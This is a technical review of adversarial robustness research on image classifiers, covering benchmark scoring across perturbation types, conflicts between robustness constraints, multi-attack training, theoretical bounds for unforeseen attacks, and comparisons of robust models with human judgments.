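### Budgets without a common unit

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests models on 23 kinds of change, with budgets of 75 for L1, 2 for L2 and 4/255 for L-infinity. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every colour value by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6.1 and an L1 size of about 2,361, both far over budget. Changing 75 values from their minimum to their maximum uses exactly the L1 budget but exceeds the L-infinity budget by a factor of about 64. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another, and comparing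 them with degrees of rotation or thickness of fog is harder still.

ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, matches budgets across attacks by how hard they are to resist. For each attack, the researchers trained networks against it at a series of budgets and recorded the best accuracy at each test budget. They then chose six test budgets at which the best accuracy was about the same as L-infinity-trained networks achieve against L-infinity changes of 1 to 32 brightness levels. Raw budgets vary widely between attacks; the networks the researchers compared were trained with a budget of 2 for warping and 8,192 for fog.

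A model's score against one attack is

100 × (sum of its accuracy at the six budgets) / (sum of the specialists' accuracy at the same budgets).

A model that averages 30% accuracy where the specialist models average 60% scores 50. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on six attacks: L1 noise, warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with striped patterns.

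This makes budgets equal only in their difficulty for the specialists. Two equally difficult changes may still differ greatly in how visible they are or how likely anyone is to use them. The calibration also depends on the quality of each attack. If the fog attack is weak, the specialists will seem more robust to fog than they are, and the procedure will choose thicker fog to compensate.

The table shows results on ImageNet-100, with budgets on a scale of 0 to 255 per colour value.

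| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Score, L-infinity | Score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity, 16, and L2, 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

L-infinity training helped against unseen attacks, but only up to a point. Raising its budget from 4 to 16 levels improved the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowered the score for unseen attacks by about 5 points, a decline that measuring only L-infinity robustness would have missed. L2 training did better on unseen attacks, and training on both norms used twice the computing power for almost no further gain.

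#### The choice of attacks decides the ranking

A 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has eight main attacks. Some are strange, such as overlaying wood grain or coloured polygons (the Kaleidoscope attack). In each, the attacker adjusts the numbers that control the effect, within an Lp limit. The researchers used a human study to check that the pictures kept their meaning. The new score is the average accuracy across the eight attacks, without the comparison to specialists. The table gives per cent accuracy for some of the models and shows three of the eight attacks separately.

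| Model | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | JPEG | Snow | Kaleidoscope | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 46.2 | 27.7 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 27.1 | 8.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training | 76.1 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 30.2 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

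DINOv2, a large model with no adversarial training, ranks first. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that models don't need Lp robustness to be robust to unforeseen attacks, and that general progress in computer vision has made models somewhat more robust to these attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large is the clearest example. It has no L-infinity robustness, but its average robustness to unforeseen attacks is close to that of the adversarially trained models.

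But DINOv2's lead depends on a single attack. Without Kaleidoscope, it would average 25.1%, below the adversarially trained ViT-base at 28.3%. Nobody has a principled reason to give Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons the same weight as snow in the average, so the order of the top models depends partly on which attacks the researchers invented.

An average also overstates every model's robustness to an attacker who can choose among attacks. If the attacker can use any of the eight attacks on each picture, a model's accuracy can't exceed its lowest score against a single attack, which is at most 8.1% for ViT-base and 2.5% for ConvNeXt-base.

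Kang and colleagues advised against training on the test attacks, because those attacks would then no longer be unforeseen. But no one can enforce this with a public benchmark. For example, a recent training method, described below, uses 21 attacks, including all eight from the 2023 version.

### When the test differs from the training

Changing only the budget is enough to show how closely a model is fitted to its training constraint. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 at several L-infinity budgets. The version trained at 1/255 had 86.80% accuracy at that budget and 20.50% at 8/255. Training at 8/255 instead raised accuracy at 8/255 to 43.10%, but lowered it to 80.27% at 1/255 and from 93.09% to 84.07% on unaltered images.

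Hou and Liu's remedy is a single network that takes the perturbation budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal signals accordingly. Its accuracy was 93.85% on unaltered images and 45.16% under attack with a budget of 8/255. They report that the network also tolerates an incorrect budget setting, but someone still has to guess how strong the attack will be. The accuracy under attack was measured with a 20-step gradient attack, not the stronger AutoAttack.

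#### Why two constraints can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, no model can resist two kinds of change at once. In their example, each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the correct label. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its average is shifted slightly towards the label, by η.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Their sum then averages 300 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is almost always right. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift the sum by 600 and reverse the answer. The same attacker can barely change the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on it is safe.

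By contrast, an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 by spending the whole budget on it, but spending it on the weak features moves their sum by only 2. By the theorem, no classifier's average error against these two attackers can be below 50%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between robustness to L-infinity noise and robustness to small rotations and shifts. The data in their proof are far simpler than photographs, and they say that such results need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

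On real images the conflict was milder. A CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity noise of 4/255 scored 71.0% under that noise, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L-infinity and L1 noise for each image. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised the 16.4% to 61.1%. A separate model trained only on L1 noise scored 66.2% under L1 noise, so 66.2% might have been possible against both without any conflict.

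A model that resists each attack separately can still be vulnerable to a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a model on both noise and rotations, and its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one. When the attacker could use part of each budget on the same picture, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

#### Adding attacks one at a time

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a much longer list of attacks in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. They started with an L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 model, trained it further on one attack after another, and measured how each round changed its accuracy against the other attacks. Overall, the losses in accuracy were larger than the gains.

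Training on Lp noise made the model more robust to most of the other changes, such as fog and blur, but training on most of those changes reduced Lp robustness. Training on the pixelation attack even made the model less robust to pixelation. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the model's parameters drifting too far from values that had worked for earlier attacks.

Their own method picks one attack for each training step, favouring those that have recently improved robustness overall while still sampling neglected ones. They report better overall robustness with little computation. The method still requires a list of attacks in advance.

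In text, protection carried over between similar changes, as it did between the two botnet attacks that relied on the same feature. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares a spam detector trained on a few kinds of altered message with one trained on all of them. On five unseen attacks from the same family, the first detector was at most 2.3 percentage points behind the second. On lookalike characters, which change how the computer encodes a letter, it was 19.8 points behind.

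### A theory of unforeseen attacks

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal ask when protection against the perturbations used in training, the source set S, should carry over to the perturbations available to an attacker, the target set T. They call an attack unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. They study how much the worst-case loss grows when the attacker moves from S to T.

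Their answer uses the features h(x) that a network computes from an image. The variation over a set N is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

V(h, N) = E over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

If the features hardly move anywhere in T, the classifier's loss can't grow much there. Dai and colleagues prove that the extra loss is at most V(h, T) times a constant that depends on how sharply the final layers and the loss respond to changes in the features.

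The defender can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T, so the theory relies on an expansion function s that satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every network h under consideration. If such a function exists, reducing variation on the known set S also limits variation on the unknown set T.

An expansion function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the unaltered image, the variation over S is zero for every network, which gives no information about variation over other images. For linear features and sets built from Lp norms, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists, provided the features don't stretch some directions vastly more than others. For neural networks, the question is open.

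They estimated the link from 315 snapshots of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the largest ratio of target variation to source variation.

| Source | Target | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 1.72 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Source plus L2, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.14 |
| L2, 0.5 | Source plus L-infinity, 8/255 | 16.12 |

The bound is therefore much weaker for a defender who trains on L2 and faces L-infinity attacks than for one who does the reverse. Measuring the ratio also requires a known target, so the table offers no assurance about attacks nobody has thought of. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be loose and may predict losses poorly.

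The theory did lead to a useful training method, which adds a penalty for variation on the source set. With L-infinity training at 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy from 2.48% to 12.59% against an attacker who could choose among larger L-infinity noise, L2 noise, warping and recolouring, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.83% to 72.91%. Combined with perceptual adversarial training, the penalty raised accuracy against a similar set of attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, with little loss on unaltered images.

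### Robust models and human choices

Another way to compare models is by how closely their classifications match people's, regardless of their perturbation budgets. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Itay Reznik and colleagues, did this with images designed to make robust classifiers disagree with each other.

The researchers took two classifiers at a time and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A program then searched the inputs of an image generator, BigGAN, for a picture x that minimised

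−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

where f₁(A | x) is the first classifier's probability for its class and f₂(B | x) is the second's. The sum is close to zero only when each classifier is almost certain of its own answer. The search tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds and needed only the classifiers' outputs, so it couldn't fail because of misleading gradients.

The study used 1,008 images. Four classifiers make six pairs, and there are 56 ways to give the two classifiers in a pair different target classes from the eight available, with three images for each combination. The researchers excluded four participants for low effort, leaving 60, and exactly ten people judged each image. Participants chose between the two target classes, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

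| Classifier | Agreement with people on images made to target it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous. The classifiers still agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time on images that all ten people labelled the same way, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when people said they were certain. On a measure that also counted confidence, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L matched people weakly, while the other two classifiers showed no significant match.

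The four percentages had to average 50% because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image, so exactly one of them matched whichever class a person chose. One classifier could still have scored far above the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier with human-like judgement would have agreed with people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on these images, far more often than any of the four did.

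The researchers also tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench that weren't used to make the images, so their results give a better idea of the general gap between models and people. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust accuracy didn't predict which of the 17 agreed with people most. The images exist only because robust classifiers disagreed about them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

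The images lie outside the norm balls around real photographs, so the study doesn't show that these models fail against the perturbations they were trained to resist. Adversarial training teaches a model how to classify images near each training photograph, but it doesn't directly constrain the model's answers further away, where people still have firm opinions about what an image shows. All the models were also trained on ImageNet to resist L-infinity noise, so models trained for other constraints might do better.

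### Exponential misalignment

Networks confidently assign a vast region of possible images to each class, which may explain why these disagreements are so easy to find. In a March 2026 study, Salvatore and colleagues measured such regions on CIFAR-10. They started with random static and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how the resulting images were spread out.

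Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. If the variance is 9 in one direction and 1 in another, the ratio is only about 1.2.

The ratio fell from about 3,060 for an ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 150 for the most robust networks and 24 for photographs.

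The proposed link to adversarial examples is that if the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is probably close to some part of it. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region goes from a few dimensions to all 3,072. For comparison, the squared distance between two random images is about 512. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

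The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. The search starts from static, which already varies in every direction. A fragile network becomes confident after a small change, so the images it classifies as cats stay close to the original static and keep its high dimension. A robust network requires a larger change. The dimension may therefore partly measure how much an image has to change to fool the network, which robust accuracy already reflects.

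For most networks and classes the images look like static, but one of the most robust networks produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The regions for those classes had ratios of 80 to 140. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced no recognisable images, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can therefore score respectably under one constraint while the region for a class still fills much of the space.

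If this account is right, defending against one constraint after another will be slow, because each constraint covers only some of the ways to move a photograph into the wrong region. Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness requires shrinking the regions. L-infinity training already shrinks them somewhat, although nobody designed it to. But Salvatore and colleagues measured robustness only against L-infinity noise of 8/255, so it remains untested whether smaller regions also protect a model against rotation, fog or recolouring.
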